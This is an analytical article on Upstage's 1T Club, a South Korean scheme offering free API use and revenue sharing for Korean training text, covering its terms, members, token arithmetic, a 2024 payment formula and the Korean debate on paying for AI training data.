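# Sung Kim's 1T Club: Upstage's plan to collect and pay for Korean training data

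## The August 2023 launch: Kim's case for collecting Korean text and the terms offered

The 1 Trillion Token Club, or 1T Club, is a data-sharing programme that the South Korean artificial intelligence company Upstage launched on 14 August 2023. Upstage aimed to collect one trillion tokens of Korean text from media companies, universities, businesses and public bodies to train large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In return, it offered contributors free use of its models and a share of the profits from selling access to the models.

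A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, often a word or part of a word. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text, called a corpus, from the tokens before it. Most of what a model learns about a language comes from this stage. Bae Sung-beom, Upstage's communications manager, told Aju Korea Daily, "More tokens we gather, the more accurate an LLM becomes." The developer then sells access to the finished model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Developers usually charge for this by the token, so Upstage could count both what it received and what it gave in tokens.

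Upstage was less than three years old at the launch. Its co-founder and chief executive is Sung Kim, whose name also appears in English as Kim Sung-hoon and Kim Seong-hoon. According to Milken Institute's *Sung Kim*, he has been a professor of computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology since 2009, and from 2017 to 2020 he was the founding head of Clova AI, the AI division of Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine. Two weeks before the launch, an Upstage model had come first on a public leaderboard for openly released language models, with 72.3 points against 71.9 for the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. According to KED Global's *S.Korean LLM by Upstage beats global benchmark ChatGPT* (2023), Upstage's engineers had spent two months adapting Meta's LLaMA 2. Meta had already done the pre-training, and Upstage wanted the trillion tokens so that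 it could do this step itself.

### The terms

Upstage's press release for the launch, *Building a Native LLM* (2023), set a minimum of 100 million words of Korean for each partner. Books, news articles and reports all counted. Some journalists mistook the minimum for the whole club's total. Song (2023) reported in the Korea Herald article *Upstage launches alliance for AI model based in Hangeul* that the members would provide "Korean-language data totaling over 100 million words", and KED Global's *S.Korean LLM war intensifies to fend off ChatGPT* (2023) gave a total of more than 40 million. Both figures are far too small for a club named after a trillion tokens, since 100 million words is perhaps 0.03% of that.

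The first benefit was free use of the API. A partner that gave 100 million tokens could run the same number through Upstage's models at no charge. On its sign-up page, Upstage said partners who used up this allowance could continue at "a special member price". It also said it would count each contribution only after cleaning the data with its own tools.

The second benefit was a share of the profits from Upstage's API business, to be divided according to the number of tokens each partner had contributed. Upstage did not state how large the share would be, how long it would pay it, or whether it would compare a partner's tokens with those of the other partners or with the whole training corpus. Its researchers published a formula in 2024. If the comparison is with the other partners, someone who contributes 300 million tokens gets 5% of the pool when the club has 6 billion tokens in total,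 but only 0.03% once it reaches a trillion. The pool would have to grow more than 160-fold for that partner to receive the same amount. Partners could also receive nothing despite strong API sales, because a young company can sell plenty of API access without making a profit.

Both benefits depended only on how much text a contributor supplied. A page of a novel would earn as much as a page of an annual report if both passed data cleaning. These terms suit an organisation with a lot of ordinary text better than a literary publisher with a small, expensive list.

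### Kim's argument

Kim said little at the launch, and most of the reasoning in the release is the company's. In the statement Upstage published under his name, he said Korean industries needed to be able to use high-performance private LLMs freely. A private LLM here is a model that one company trains further on its internal documents and keeps behind its own security. Kim also said the club would safeguard "the rights of data providers" and lead to models that "encapsulate the essence of Korean culture and sentiment". He did not mention rates or methods of payment; the discounts and the profit share appear only in the company's text.

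Kim made a fuller case that November in his talk *The World's Best Private LLM, Created with the Right Data* (2023) at the SDF 2023 forum in Seoul. According to the organisers' summary, companies like private models because such models can learn from internal data without leaking it, and because their designers try to keep them from inventing facts. But the big technology companies train their models on foreign languages, which leaves the models weak in Korean and weaker still in Korean sentiment and regional knowledge. A Korean firm that builds a private model on top of one of these starts with the same weaknesses. Fixing them requires Korean text, and an arrangement under which the owners of that text gain something by handing it over.

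The claim about foreign models was already weak in August 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and KED Global attributed the model's rapid growth in Korea to its "excellent Korean language ability". Upstage knew this, because its own chatbot, AskUp, ran on GPT-4 and had about 1.3 million users, as KED Global had reported earlier that month. A Korean bank or manufacturer could not install GPT-4 on its own machines, so the argument for private models is stronger than the argument about language. The claims about culture and regional knowledge are hard to judge because Upstage offered no measurements.

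Kim has since made a different argument for independence, that Korea could lose access to foreign models no matter how well they write Korean. At a media event in June 2026, DigitalToday reported, he called AI a national strategic asset that any country could cut off, and he pointed to a recent American move to block foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

### Whether Korean text was scarce

In September 2023 Upstage signed an agreement with the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that distributes AI training data. According to Asia Business Daily's *Native Open LLM Rankings Released... Upstage and NIA Sign Business Agreement*, Kim said that through it "we have been able to solve the shortage of Korean language data". The club was then about a month old and had a trillion tokens to collect, so the remark was probably a ceremonial overstatement.

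Naver had already built a large Korean corpus by 2021. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Boseop Kim, HyoungSeok Kim and colleagues, 2021) described HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, for which Naver had assembled 561.8 billion tokens. Blogs supplied nearly half of them (273.6 billion), online communities 83.3 billion, and news 73.8 billion. Much of this text came from Naver's own services. When Upstage launched the 1T Club, Naver was about to unveil a successor to HyperCLOVA that had reportedly been trained on fifty years of local news and nine years of Naver blog posts.

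Developers without a portal could also gather Korean text in bulk, but they did not always share it. The team behind Polyglot-Ko, an open-source Korean model, worked with the startup TUNiB to collect 863 gigabytes, which is very roughly 86 billion words at three bytes per Korean syllable and one per space. According to Weights & Biases' *Polyglot-Ko*, the team did not release the dataset. *GECKO* (2024), a paper on another model, explains that its developers collected text from the web because high-quality Korean corpora free of licensing problems were "extremely limited".

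So the shortage was of Korean text that a newcomer could obtain and lawfully use. This is a narrower claim than the one in the release, and a better reason for the club. Upstage had no portal with two decades of users' posts on it, so it had to ask other people for text or crawl the web and take its chances with copyright. Kim had run Naver's AI division and presumably understood the advantage that Naver enjoyed. (By June 2026 Upstage had a portal too: Asia Business Daily's *Upstage, Preparing for IPO with Daum and Timely* describes its plan to combine its models with the portal site Daum.)

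Upstage was courting media companies and academia, which hold careful, edited text. The two corpora also suggest that these organisations don't hold most of the Korean that people have written online, a difficulty the release doesn't mention. Blogs make up 79% of the Polyglot-Ko collection and news only 10%. In Naver's corpus, blogs, community posts, comments and a question-and-answer site together account for about three quarters.

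### The GPT-3 figures

Upstage cited GPT-3 to show how little Korean the foreign models had been trained on. It wrote that Korean contributed 100 million tokens to that model's training, or 0.01697% of the data, ranking 28th among languages, while English contributed 45 trillion. These figures are inconsistent, because if 100 million tokens are 0.01697% of the data, the total is about 589 billion tokens, less than the English figure alone. Asia Business Daily's *Gather Korean Data to Achieve AI Independence... Upstage Launches '1T Club'* gave the English figure as 4.5 trillion, which also exceeds that total.

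*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the actual quantities. Its five datasets total 499 billion tokens, of which the training run used 300 billion, counting repeats. English made up 93% of the words. The team started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, so most likely somebody read 45 terabytes of raw web text as 45 trillion tokens of English.

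The Korean figure is better supported. 0.01697% of 499 billion is about 85 million tokens. VentureBeat reported Naver's claim that HyperCLOVA had learned from 6,500 times as much Korean data as GPT-3, and dividing 561.8 billion by 6,500 gives a similar number, 86 million. Upstage seems to have rounded this up to 100 million.

Boseop Kim and colleagues take Korean's share of the GPT-3 data from an OpenAI file whose name indicates a count of words, and the share of tokens may differ. GPT-3 used GPT-2's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that 99.1% of the text used to train that tokenizer was English. Such a tokenizer breaks Korean into very small pieces, sometimes several to a syllable, so a Korean word took many more tokens than an English one. The true number of Korean tokens may therefore be well above 85 million, but even if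 Korean's share were ten times as large, it would be less than 0.2% of the data.

Upstage was right that Korean's share was tiny. There were about 5,500 English words for every Korean word. The figures in the release imply 450,000 to one, which overstates the gap by a factor of about eighty.

GPT-3, the point of comparison, was also three years old by then, and OpenAI's data were changing. *Data Mixture Inference* uses published tokenizers to estimate the mix of text they were trained on. It puts the non-English share at 3.2% for GPT-3.5 and 39.0% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Korean is not among the eight most common non-English languages in the GPT-4o estimate, the least common of which is Hindi at 1.4%. A tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's, but these estimates suggest that a Korean company could still have complained about Korean's share a year later, although the complaint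 would have been less striking.

### How far away a trillion was

To compare the minimum contribution with the target, one has to convert words into tokens. Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so a single written word tends to take more than one token. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Arcee AI, compares five recent tokenizers on Korean web text and finds that a token covers between 1.26 and 1.72 characters on average. A word of three syllables plus the space after it is four characters, which gives 2.3 to 3.2 tokens. Two to three tokens a word seems a fair assumption. (The ratio depends partly on how much Korean the tokenizer's makers feed it. Upstage's engineers used a sample that was 22% Korean for their 2026 model, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).)

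Asia Business Daily reported that, at the launch, Upstage was in talks with more than twenty data providers. Twenty providers contributing the minimum would have supplied 2 billion words, or 4 to 6 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the trillion-token target. Upstage would have needed between 3,300 and 5,000 providers of that size to reach the target.

Cleaning the text would increase the number of partners needed. The Polyglot-Ko team lost 28% of its data in cleaning, going from 1.2 terabytes to 863 gigabytes. With the same loss, Upstage would need roughly 4,600 to 7,000 partners, although edited articles should lose less than blog posts. If Upstage was using "words" loosely and meant a minimum of 100 million tokens, it would need 10,000 partners even before cleaning.

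Partners could give more than the minimum, but twenty of them would each have to supply 50 billion tokens to reach one trillion. That is about two thirds of all the news in Naver's corpus. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day at 300 words each produces about 22 million words a year. It could meet the 100-million-word minimum with about five years of back issues, but it would need more than 750 years of them to supply 50 billion tokens.

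A few billion tokens could still have been useful. English Wikipedia supplied only 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens available for GPT-3, but Brown and colleagues valued it enough to train on it 3.4 times over, while they used less than half of their Common Crawl text. Twenty partners contributing the minimum would have given Upstage a Korean collection somewhat larger than English Wikipedia, of similar or better quality, and with permission to use it. That would have been worth building, but it would have fallen far short of a trillion tokens, and Upstage would still have needed another source for most of its Korean text.

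### The confidentiality promise

Publishers considering such an offer would naturally worry that the model will reproduce their text. Upstage said it would use the data only for pre-training, "effectively mitigating the risk of data extraction", and that its own "jailbreak check" would complete "an impenetrable defense against external data breaches".

A company that keeps the promise cannot show a partner's articles to customers as search results or pass the files to another firm. But the promise does little to stop the model from reproducing the articles, because models memorise text during pre-training. Pre-training adjusts the model until it predicts the next token of these particular texts well, and a model that has memorised a passage predicts it perfectly. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 of large models "with the capacity to memorize vast amounts of content". Researchers have since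 induced language models to reproduce long passages of books and news articles word for word.

Models do not reproduce most of their training text in this way. When Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 did better on test questions it had seen in training, they found a minimal effect on most of the tests. This suggests that a model often retains little from brief exposure to a text, though a test score is a poor measure of verbatim recall. Repetition raises the risk, and developers tend to repeat the text they value most. The GPT-3 team sampled its better datasets two or three times and accepted "a small amount of overfitting" in exchange for quality. Books and articles from the 1T Club would have been natural candidates for repetition too, so the partners with the best text may have faced the greatest risk of a model reproducing it.

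The jailbreak check is a separate safeguard. Such a check can block jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, when they arrive through the company's API, but not when the model runs on someone else's computer. Upstage had become known that summer for openly released models, which anyone can download and run without the company's filters. A cautious publisher would have wanted to know whether Upstage might release a club-trained model the same way, how often it would repeat each text in training, and whether it would test the finished model for verbatim copying. Neither the press release nor the sign-up page covers these questions.

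## The members on record and the models said to use their data

Upstage has publicly named two members of the 1T Club, the data agency NIA and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety. Both are public bodies, although Upstage had aimed its offer largely at publishers and companies. Upstage announced that both had promised data, but did not report that either had delivered any. Yet in 2024 Amazon, which distributes Upstage's models through its cloud service, credited the club's data with improving two of those models.

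### Talks and membership

At the launch, Upstage said it had "initiated conversations with dozens of entities" and would approach large corporations later. Asia Business Daily and KED Global reported talks with about 20 organisations, while Aju Korea Daily wrote that some 20 partners "will work together to contribute". All three outlets were reporting the same announcement, so Aju's partners were most likely the organisations that Upstage was still talking to. Neither Upstage nor the outlets named any of them.

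A publisher that talks to Upstage may never sign an agreement. If it signs, it may send nothing, perhaps because its lawyers find that it doesn't own the rights to part of its archive. If it sends text, Upstage's cleaning software may remove much of it. There is public evidence of a signed agreement for NIA and the ministry, but only of a conversation for the twenty or so organisations at the launch.

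### NIA

NIA was the first member on record. Upstage (2023) announced on 5 September that the agency had joined the club and "promised to provide quality data", but the agreement was mainly about Upstage's use of AI Hub (NIA's public site for AI training data) and a joint plan to build a ranking of Korean-language models. Upstage did not say how much text NIA would give, of what kind, or when.

NIA's membership seems to have added little. NIA already offered AI Hub's data to developers for free, as Upstage noted in the same announcement. Joining would have mattered only if NIA gave the club unpublished text, and Upstage didn't say it would. NIA's public data probably wouldn't have earned a payout either. In the payment system that *1 Trillion Token (1TT) Platform* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2024) described a year later, software removes text already public on the web before counting a contributor's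 tokens.

NIA did get something it wanted. Its director, Hwang Jong-seong, said developers in Korea and abroad could now make use of AI Hub's data, and getting its data used is a large part of the agency's job. (In August 2026 data moved in the other direction, when NIA put training sets built by Upstage and four other developers on AI Hub, as Edaily reported.)

A week after the agreement, Kim presented the club in Washington at a forum of the South Korean and American governments. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Presents as Korea's Representative at the Korea-US ICT Policy Forum*, he said the club gathered good data by sharing revenue with content providers, which made a model's output more trustworthy and ethical, and he called for government cooperation. The club's only named member at that point was giving its data away for free.

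### The Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard

The ranking opened on 27 September 2023 as the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard. Developers submitted models, and the system ranked them by their average score on five tests in Korean. KT Cloud supplied the infrastructure. Upstage kept the questions private so that nobody could train a model on them. Any NIA data used in the tests therefore had to stay out of training, so the leaderboard can't count as a delivery of text to the club.

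Upstage (2023) exaggerated somewhat when it advertised the leaderboard as "not a simple translation" of the English one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard*, explain that they made four of the five tests by translating English ones with GPT-4. Human reviewers then checked three of these for $80,000. The fourth, a set of 10,000 questions, went unchecked because reviewing it would have cost an estimated $720,000.

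Only the fifth test, on common sense, was originally written in Korean. It had about 800 of the leaderboard's nearly 27,000 questions but counted for a fifth of the average. Upstage built it with a team at Korea University, partly to catch false stories like the notorious chatbot claim that Sejong, the fifteenth-century king, threw a MacBook.

Developers entered more than 500 models in the leaderboard's first two months, but submissions were down to 123 by July 2024. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2*, attribute the decline to the gap between a model's score and its usefulness. They show a high-ranking model that answered in awkward phrases mixed with stray symbols. Their replacement leaderboard has nine tests, four of them written from Korean sources, including one on Korean knowledge and one on Korean social values. Upstage had launched the club on the argument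 that foreign models understood Korean culture poorly, but in the leaderboard's first year it could measure very little of a model's understanding of that culture.

### The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety

The ministry signed its agreement on 5 December 2023. Upstage (2023) wrote that the ministry "plans to provide high-quality food and drug data" by taking part in the club. In return, it would get technical advice on generative AI and help preventing leaks of sensitive information. Upstage again gave no volume or date. In the statement Upstage published, the minister, Oh Yu-kyung, spoke about using AI to improve the ministry's information services but didn't mention contributing data.

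At 300 words a page, the club's minimum of 100 million words is more than 300,000 pages. A drug regulator may well hold that many, but companies will have submitted a lot of them in confidence. Upstage did not say whether the ministry had to meet the minimum or the club had waived it for public bodies.

In a later project, Upstage and the ministry trained a public chatbot on the ministry's internal manuals to answer questions about cosmetics regulations. The chatbot was a service for the ministry, and there is no indication that Upstage also used the manuals to train its general models.

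NIA's and the ministry's memberships are little evidence of whether the club's payment terms were attractive. NIA exists partly to distribute data, and the ministry wanted help with AI. Neither depends on selling text, so unlike a newspaper or a publisher, neither had to consider whether a share of Upstage's profits would make up for the readers or licence fees it might lose to a chatbot.

### Publishers and companies

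Searches in Korean and English found no newspaper, publisher, university or private company that Upstage has named as a member, no later count of members or tokens, and no notice that the club has closed. The 2024 paper on the payment system identifies no contributor. The sign-up page, Upstage's *Up 1 Trillion Token Club is looking for partners!*, is undated and still invites applications. Some firms may have joined quietly, since a publisher might not want its writers to learn from a press release that it had licensed their work. But Upstage had good reason to advertise a well-known private member, and it publicised both of its public-sector members.

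Upstage reached an agreement with the Chosun Ilbo, a large newspaper, apparently in 2025. According to Venture Square's *Upstage, Chosun Ilbo Sign Agreement for 'Joint Development of Media AI'*, the newspaper was to provide 4.1 million articles from 105 years of publication, along with a database of 350,000 people. Kim called the archive "a treasure". If the articles average 300 words, they contain about 1.2 billion words, twelve times the club's minimum.

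The Chosun Ilbo is the kind of partner the club was meant to attract, but the announcement describes an agreement between two companies and does not mention the club. The terms also differ from the club's. The newspaper was to get a proofreading tool for its own newsroom first, followed by jointly developed services for translation, search and fact-checking, some of which the two companies hoped to sell. A newspaper can value a proofreading tool much more easily than an unstated share of a startup's future profits. The Chosun Ilbo may also have been a member of the club, but neither company announced that it was.

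Even so, Upstage would have needed some 270 to 400 archives of this size to reach a trillion tokens.

### Solar Mini and Solar Pro

The evidence that the club produced any training data comes from two press releases. Amazon (2024) announced on 21 March that Solar Mini, a small Upstage model, was available on its cloud service, and said Upstage had trained it on "data provided by the 1 Trillion Token Club". Amazon (2024) made a similar statement in its 4 December release for Solar Pro, a model about twice the size. Both releases quote Kim, but not about the club. Neither gives the amount of data or names a contributor.

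Amazon described the Solar Mini data as Korean "texts, books, news articles, reports, and theses". This nearly matches what Upstage requested at the launch, which Asia Business Daily gave as "text, books, articles, reports, and papers". It is also an odd description of what an AI data agency and a food and drug regulator would supply. Either the club had other members, whom Upstage never named, or somebody copied the description from the original appeal. The second seems at least as likely, because the March release is careless elsewhere. For example, it refers to Solar Mini's "smaller training dataset of 10.7 billion parameters", but parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, not a measure of its training data.

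Amazon reported that Solar Mini topped Hugging Face's English leaderboard in December 2023, the same month the ministry signed its agreement, so the ministry's data is very unlikely to have been in that version. If that version already included the club's text, the text came from NIA or from unnamed members. If Upstage added the text between December and March, it did not contribute to the December result.

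Amazon's wording is also hard to reconcile with the promise to use partners' text only for pre-training. In the March release, Amazon said that Upstage had applied "finetuning techniques" to the club's data. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage in which a developer adapts a finished model to particular tasks. This may be more imprecise wording, but Upstage had also weakened its promise by September 2023. In its announcement with NIA that month, it promised to use partners' data "only for model training purposes", which covers both stages.

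### What "copyright-free" can mean

Amazon called the data "copyright-free" in both releases. Taken literally, this can't be true of most modern books, news articles and theses. Korean copyright lasts seventy years after an author's death, so a novel from the 1990s is still protected, as is nearly every thesis and feature article a language model would learn current Korean from. Some Korean text is free of copyright, including old literature, laws and official notices. The ministry could have supplied plenty of official notices, but Amazon didn't list them.

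"Copyright-free" probably means that the owners had given permission, since Upstage would have had no need to offer anyone a share of its profits for text that nobody owned. The term may be a poor translation of a Korean phrase for "free of copyright problems".

Permission is useful, but it is a weaker assurance than freedom from copyright because it is valid only if the organisation that gave it had the right to. A newspaper may not own its freelancers' work or the agency reports it prints, and a university does not usually own its students' theses. A customer relying on the term "copyright-free" would need to know who gave permission and for which texts, but Amazon and Upstage published neither. For most of the material, the term can only mean "cleared for use", and customers have to take the companies' word even for that.

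### Why the benchmark scores don't help

Amazon claimed that the club's data had "evolved" both models' understanding of cultural nuances and made their answers more accurate. In March it said that this prevented hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate, but by December it said only that this mitigated them. As evidence of Solar Mini's quality, it cited a score of 74.2 on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

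That leaderboard tested models in English on subjects such as school science and arithmetic. A model could do well without knowing any Korean, so the score does not show whether it knows about Korean culture. Upstage was running a Korean leaderboard at the time, but Amazon did not cite a result from it.

A Korean score would not have shown what the club's text added either. To find that out, Upstage would have had to train the same model twice, once with the club's text and once with an equal amount of other Korean text, and compare the two on Korean tests. It published no version of either model trained without the club's data. Comparing Solar Mini with Upstage's earlier models doesn't isolate the effect of the club's text, because the models differ in much more than one source of text. The leaderboard also changed. Upstage's best model scored 73 in August 2023, before the club had any known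 members, but Hugging Face averaged four tests then and six later.

The same goes for Solar Pro. Amazon reported a 50% improvement over Solar Mini on "key benchmarks", but Solar Pro had 22 billion parameters to Solar Mini's 10.7 billion, and larger models usually do better even when trained on the same data. Solar Pro's leaderboard rankings were for a preview version from September 2024, not the model Amazon was announcing.

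## The 2024 payment platform: how a contributor's share is calculated

In September 2024, thirteen months after the 1T Club launched, seven Upstage researchers, not including Sung Kim, described the 1 Trillion Token Platform (1TT Platform), a system for collecting contributors' text and paying for it. Their short paper does not mention the 1T Club, but it describes the same exchange, a share of API income in return for text. It also gives a formula for calculating that share, which the 2023 offer did not.

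Park and colleagues start with the drawbacks of other ways to get training text. A web crawler may pick up copyrighted pages. The quality of text that a language model writes, or that software reads from scanned pages, depends on the model, and the best models often have limits on commercial use. The remaining source is text that its owners have never made public, which they are unlikely to give away for free.

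### From upload to payout

A contributor, which can be a person or an organisation, uploads a dataset through a web page. Dataverse, Upstage's open-source program for preparing training text, then discards poor passages by rules of thumb and removes duplicates. This stage should also remove anything Upstage already holds and anything publicly available on the web. The platform counts the tokens that remain and works out each contributor's payment:

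reward = (contributor's filtered tokens ÷ all contributors' filtered tokens) × API revenue × α

Here α (alpha) is the portion of revenue that Upstage sets aside for contributors. Park and colleagues give no value for it.

The formula bases a contributor's share on their tokens relative to those of the other contributors, regardless of the size of the rest of the training corpus. Upstage had left this question open in 2023. Upstage therefore pays α times its revenue in total, whether contributors supplied half the corpus or a thousandth of it. A new contributor's payment comes out of the other contributors' shares and doesn't raise that total, so existing contributors have good reason to want a small pool, while Upstage has good reason to let it grow.

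The 2023 offer was a share of profits. Park and colleagues still use the term "profit sharing", but their formula calculates the share from revenue. A revenue share pays out from the first sale, even if the company is losing money, and Upstage can't shrink it by booking more expenses. But the paper adds that the rate, α, should take account of the cost of running the service. If a contract fixes α for several years, contributors do better than under the 2023 terms. If Upstage can reset α before each payout, it can cut the rate in a bad year, which makes the arrangement more like a profit share. The paper refers to "predefined" arrangements, which suggests a fixed rate, but it gives no rule for changing the rate.

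The formula also leaves unclear which revenue counts. Its symbol refers to the API, but the definition beneath it covers all revenue from the company's services. A bank that installs a private model on its own servers might pay a licence fee and never use the API. Kim had based his case for the club largely on private models, so a contributor would want those sales included.

Each contributor gets a dashboard showing its share of the pool, its token count, its earnings so far and an estimate of the next payment, which the platform projects from revenue since the last payout date. The dashboard also shows how the token count changed at each stage of filtering, and the API usage and revenue used to calculate the reward. A publisher could therefore see which stages removed its text, but it could not check other contributors' token counts or Upstage's revenue, because Upstage supplies both figures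 and the paper makes no provision for an outside audit.

Park and colleagues illustrate all this with a screenshot and a demonstration video. They report no payments to anyone.

### What a contributor might earn

Suppose, using invented figures, that Upstage earns 1 billion won from its API in a year and sets α at 10%, so contributors divide 100 million won. A contributor with 300 million of the pool's 6 billion tokens has a 5% share and receives 5 million won, or about $3,700 at the approximate 2024 rate of 1,350 won to the dollar. The table shows how the payment changes with the filter and the size of the pool.

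| Case | Contributor's tokens | Pool | Share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 million | 6 billion | 5% | 5 million won |
| Filter halves this contributor's text only | 150 million | 5.85 billion | 2.56% | 2.56 million won |
| Filter halves everyone's text | 150 million | 3 billion | 5% | 5 million won |
| Pool grows, revenue stays flat | 300 million | 1 trillion | 0.03% | 30,000 won |

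A strict filter reduces a contributor's payment only if it removes a larger share of that contributor's text than of the others'. Growth of the pool affects the payment far more than the filter does.

The other benefit, free use of the API, is easier to value, though Upstage quoted no price on the club's sign-up page. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, which is probably high for a small model in 2024, 300 million free tokens are worth $300. The Chosun Ilbo's archive covers 105 years of journalism and contains perhaps 2.5 to 3.7 billion tokens, for which the newspaper would have received free use worth less than $4,000.

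Contributors receive the free tokens once, while payouts recur, but new members dilute only the payouts. On the same assumptions, a year's payout is worth more than the free tokens until the pool reaches about 74 billion tokens. If the club had come close to its goal, a partner with no use for the API would have received very little.

### Whether this is fair pay

The formula has advantages over selling an archive for a fixed sum. Contributors earn more if the model sells well, and they don't have to predict its sales. Every contributor gets the same rate per token, so a regional newspaper without a legal department does no worse than a national one. The rule is also simple enough to check with a calculator, provided the inputs are accurate.

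Paying only for new text is sensible up to a point. It stops a contributor from padding an upload with copied web pages, and another copy of a page that Upstage already has adds little to the model. But text can be public and still belong to someone. Many newspaper articles are free to read online, and under this rule a newspaper could give Upstage permission to train on them and earn nothing, because the filter would remove them before the count. If Upstage had already crawled the articles, the newspaper would have cured a legal problem for free. Park and colleagues themselves warn that crawling can collect copyrighted material, yet their formula puts no price on permission to use it. The scheme suits owners of paywalled or undigitised archives much better. (It is also unclear who gets the tokens when two newspapers upload the same news agency report.)

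Another objection is that every token still earns the same amount, as under the 2023 terms, no matter how much expert work went into the text. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which a buyer who underpays saves money at first but loses later, as sellers stop offering data. The result depends on the assumption that underpaid sellers leave, which is plausible here because the owner of a valuable archive can withhold it.

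People usually defend a flat rate by saying that nobody knows what else to count. *Should ChatGPT and Bard Share Revenue with Their Data Providers?* (2023) compares AI developers with the photo agency Getty Images, which sets its contributors' rates by how often customers download their pictures. No similar count exists for how often a language model uses a text, so any fixed rate for one provider over another would be "arbitrary but not data-driven". An equal rate per token is also arbitrary, but it gives contributors less to argue about.

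For future work, Park and colleagues suggest letting the company post requests for text of a particular subject, format or language, and giving contributors a reputation score so that the company can favour reliable ones. These changes would help Upstage get better text, but wouldn't raise the pay for it unless Upstage also attached a higher rate to a request or a good score. Park and colleagues don't propose a higher rate, and their plans don't address dilution or who sets α. A contract could deal with both, for instance by guaranteeing early members a minimum payment per token and letting an auditor inspect the accounts.

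Authors are in a weaker position than publishers. Kim promised in 2023 to safeguard the rights of "data providers", and the provider is whoever uploads the text. If a publisher contributes a thousand novels, the platform pays the publisher, and any payment to the novelists depends on their contracts. The paper allows individual contributors, so an author who has kept the rights could upload directly, but would hardly find it worth the trouble, because a novel of 200,000 tokens would earn about 3,300 won a year in the example above.

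### Paying by measured effect

Some researchers would pay for the difference a dataset makes to the model. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, keep a base price per token and add a premium:

price = base price × tokens × (1 + β × score)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much it affects a contributor's share. If β is zero, contributors are paid by token count alone. A quarter of the score comes from features of the text, such as how unpredictable its words are. The rest comes from estimates of the text's effect on a small stand-in model. The most direct estimate comes from training the stand-in on everyone's text, training it again without one contributor's text, and measuring how much worse it performs.

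Upstage's formula could use the same weighting. If β were 1, and the contributor with 300 million tokens scored 1 while everyone else scored 0, that contributor's tokens would count double. Its share would rise from 5% to 9.5%, and its payment from 5 million won to about 9.5 million. The others would receive less, and Upstage would pay the same total.

The evidence for the method is limited. Xu and colleagues tested it with only twelve training examples in each of three subjects, using a simple classifier in place of a language model. Token counts had almost no relation to measured gain, with a rank correlation of −0.007 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). This supports the complaint about flat rates, but only weakly because the test was so small. The score based on leaving a source out had a correlation of 0.986, but they compared it with essentially the same measurement,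 as they acknowledge. The combined score, on which the price depends, had a correlation of only 0.483.

Contributors' shares are harder to calculate when their texts overlap. If two newspapers cover the same events, removing either one hardly affects the model, so both look worthless, even though removing both would make the model noticeably worse. The standard remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every possible combination of the others. Calculating it exactly for twenty contributors would require more than a million training runs. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this repeated retraining as an obstacle and calls for methods that need less computation. Random sampling reduces the number of runs, but even a few dozen would be impractical for a full-sized model.

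Contributors would still have to trust Upstage, which would presumably run the measurements. Xu and colleagues propose a chain of cryptographic records that would reveal later tampering, but not whether the company had done the calculation correctly. A publisher can understand a token count, and might reasonably prefer that crude rule to a better one that only Upstage could apply. A few published rates for different kinds of text would probably be a more practical improvement than either.

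### The Korean dispute over paying for training text

How much Upstage has to offer for text depends partly on what it could lawfully use without permission. Korean law has had a general fair-use exception since 2011. It covers uses that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *「생성형 인공지능의 저작물 학습에 대한 저작권법상 “공정이용” 안내서」 발간* (2026). It is unclear whether the exception covers AI training.

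In November 2025 the National Assembly's research service urged the government to help develop standard contract terms and ways to calculate and distribute compensation, according to MLex's *South Korea parliamentary agency urges government to ease AI copyright conflicts* (2025). It also wanted mandatory disclosure of training data, which would help a contributor check whether a developer had used its text.

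Meanwhile, the National AI Strategy Committee, the country's highest AI policy body, was preparing a plan that would let developers train first and pay later. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash* describes this as use without creators' prior permission. *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose ‘use first, pay later’ stance* (Park, 2026) reports that creator and copyright groups rejected the plan in a joint statement in January 2026, arguing that it would weaken their control over their works.

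At a meeting on 15 January the committee said that the principle did not apply to works with a clear owner and an established market, including news and books. For these works, it said, developers should negotiate first. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*, Shin Hansoo of the Korea Newspaper Association told the meeting that "data is the private property of copyright holders" and asked for clear rules to protect it. Kim Siyul of the Korean Publishers Association called for proper compensation and more trade in data. Industry representatives replied that small companies could not seek permission for every work. Cho Younggi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted that anyone would agree to a government formula for compensation.

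The club gives both sides of this argument some support. It shows that a small AI company can ask for permission in bulk and offer to pay, which weakens the claim that licensing is impractical. But Upstage has named only two members, both public bodies, which is poor evidence of a working market. The committee also wanted fair use to cover some training in the public interest, such as the government's project to build Korean foundation models, in which Upstage has taken part. Developers covered by such an exception would have less reason to pay.

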